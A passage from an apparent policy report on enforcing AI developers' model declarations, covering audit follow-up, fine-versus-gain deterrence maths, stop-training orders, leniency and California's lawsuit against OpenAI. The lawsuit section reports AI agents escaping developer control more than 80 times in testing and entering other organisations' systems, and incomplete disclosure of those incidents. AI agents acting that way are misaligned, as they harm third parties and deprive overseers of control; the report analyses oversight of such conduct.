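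The overseer should therefore check the answer against a source that Larkfield doesn't control. If Larkfield says the chips were generating text, the power-meter test described earlier can help. It should find no sign of a large training run if the answer is true.

If the answer holds up, the overseer should record the cause and close the question. If it doesn't, the overseer should widen the inquiry to Larkfield's other sites, its earlier declarations and anything else the same person signed. US auditing standards similarly require an auditor who finds an apparently deliberate misstatement to reconsider how far to trust the company's other evidence.

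Finally, the overseer should report the size of the gap, the company's explanation and whatever the overseer couldn't check. If a faction seems to be responsible, the report should go to the board before it goes to the managers involved. A private assessor can do little more than this, but a regulator can impose a penalty.

### Penalties and gains

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

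chance of detection × penalty > gain from hiding the model

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At that rate, a company earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. Three per cent of $20 billion is $600 million.

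The gains in this table are invented.

| Gain from hiding the model | Chance of detection needed under SB 53 | Chance of detection needed under the EU's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 of safety assessments avoided | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| $50 million from an earlier launch | Even certain detection is not enough | 8% |
| $400 million from a lead over rivals | Even certain detection is not enough | 67% |

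The study of Arthur Andersen's former clients suggested that at most about a third of large corporate frauds come to light. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the EU's maximum penalty would deter violations that gain a company up to $200 million, and SB 53's would deter those that gain it up to about $333,000. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the actual deterrent is usually weaker.

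A developer that left a model out of four quarterly summaries might owe $4 million in California if a court counted each summary as a separate violation. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Neither penalty would change the result much.

The fine is only part of the cost, however. Volkswagen's US penalties came to $4.3 billion, but repairs, buybacks and other costs raised its estimated US bill to about $21 billion. A developer caught hiding a model could also lose customers, government contracts and staff. Those losses might deter a company that is willing to pay SB 53's fine, though they depend on the public learning about the case.

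### Stopping a run, personal liability and leniency

An order to stop training costs a developer much more than a small fine. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving Larkfield's 40,000 chips in Ohio idle costs $1.9 million a day, so ten days would cost about 19 times SB 53's maximum fine. The developer can save a checkpoint and resume later, so it loses time but not the training already done.

If regulators stopped a run after every alarm like the one in the earlier calculation, 72 per cent of the stops would affect developers that had hidden nothing. It would be fairer to wait for a second, independent alarm, or to stop only the run in question for a few days while inspectors copy its files.

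Regulators also need the power to order a developer to stop training. California's SB 53 provides for fines but not for such orders, although the state can ask a court for an injunction under its general business law. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but it is unclear whether this power covers a model still in training in another country.

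Personal liability would make it harder for an executive to treat a fine as a business expense. In Britain, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can act against managers who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. An AI law could name one executive as responsible for the declaration. The "reasonable steps" test is important because a faction may have deceived that executive too.

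Heavy penalties give a company that has already hidden a model more reason to keep hiding it. Leniency for voluntary correction reduces that incentive. For example, when a British taxpayer has deliberately concealed income, the minimum penalty is usually 30 per cent of the unpaid tax if they confess unprompted, and 50 per cent if they confess only after the tax authority starts asking questions.

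For a hidden AI model, the discount for confessing might have to be larger. If a developer facing a $600 million fine thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, its expected fine is $120 million, so confessing saves it money only if the reduced fine is lower than that. But if confessing were almost free, a developer could hide a model for six months, benefit from it and then correct its declaration. A sensible compromise would be to waive the penalty for mistakes corrected within, say, 30 days, and to shrink the discount the longer the developer waits.

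Leniency also works better if the company fears that someone else will report first. Under a policy the US Justice Department introduced in 2024, a company that receives an internal whistleblower's report can still qualify for leniency if it tells the department within 120 days, even if the employee has already done so. Similar terms for AI would give a board that learned of a hidden project a strong reason to disclose it quickly.

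### California's case against OpenAI

California's enforcement case is the most advanced so far. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued the company on 16 November. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the lawsuit was the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

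The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law. The first alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges that unsafe testing put the public at risk. Neither claim is for failing to declare a model or report an incident. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could in principle use it against a violation of SB 53. But Goyal and colleagues concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

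Disclosure still matters to the case as evidence. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that outside researchers had also found fewer incidents than OpenAI described to investigators.

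In this real case, part of the gap between the records may be innocent. Some of the other incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may have defined incidents more narrowly in public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these incidents itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The comparison still suggests that an official investigation can obtain more information than voluntary disclosure. But the state can't be sure that 80 is the full number, because the figure comes from OpenAI.

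The complaint says that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. It also says, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. No court has ruled on these claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked the public for information.

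The state wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, but courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, because the company had broken the same law and a related advertising law many thousands of times.

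### Other investigations

Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A coalition of state attorneys general has demanded more openness from OpenAI about the breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

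An official confirmed on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to the Reuters report *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC has no rule requiring companies to declare their models. It can act against deceptive business practices, which CNA says could include hiding known dangers or making false claims about safeguards. The FTC might therefore be able to act against a developer that falsely told customers it had disclosed all its internal models, but probably not against one that made no such claim.

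Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that don't comply with its binding requests for information. It doesn't seem to have fined any yet, and no regulator appears to have penalised a developer for leaving a model out of a declaration.
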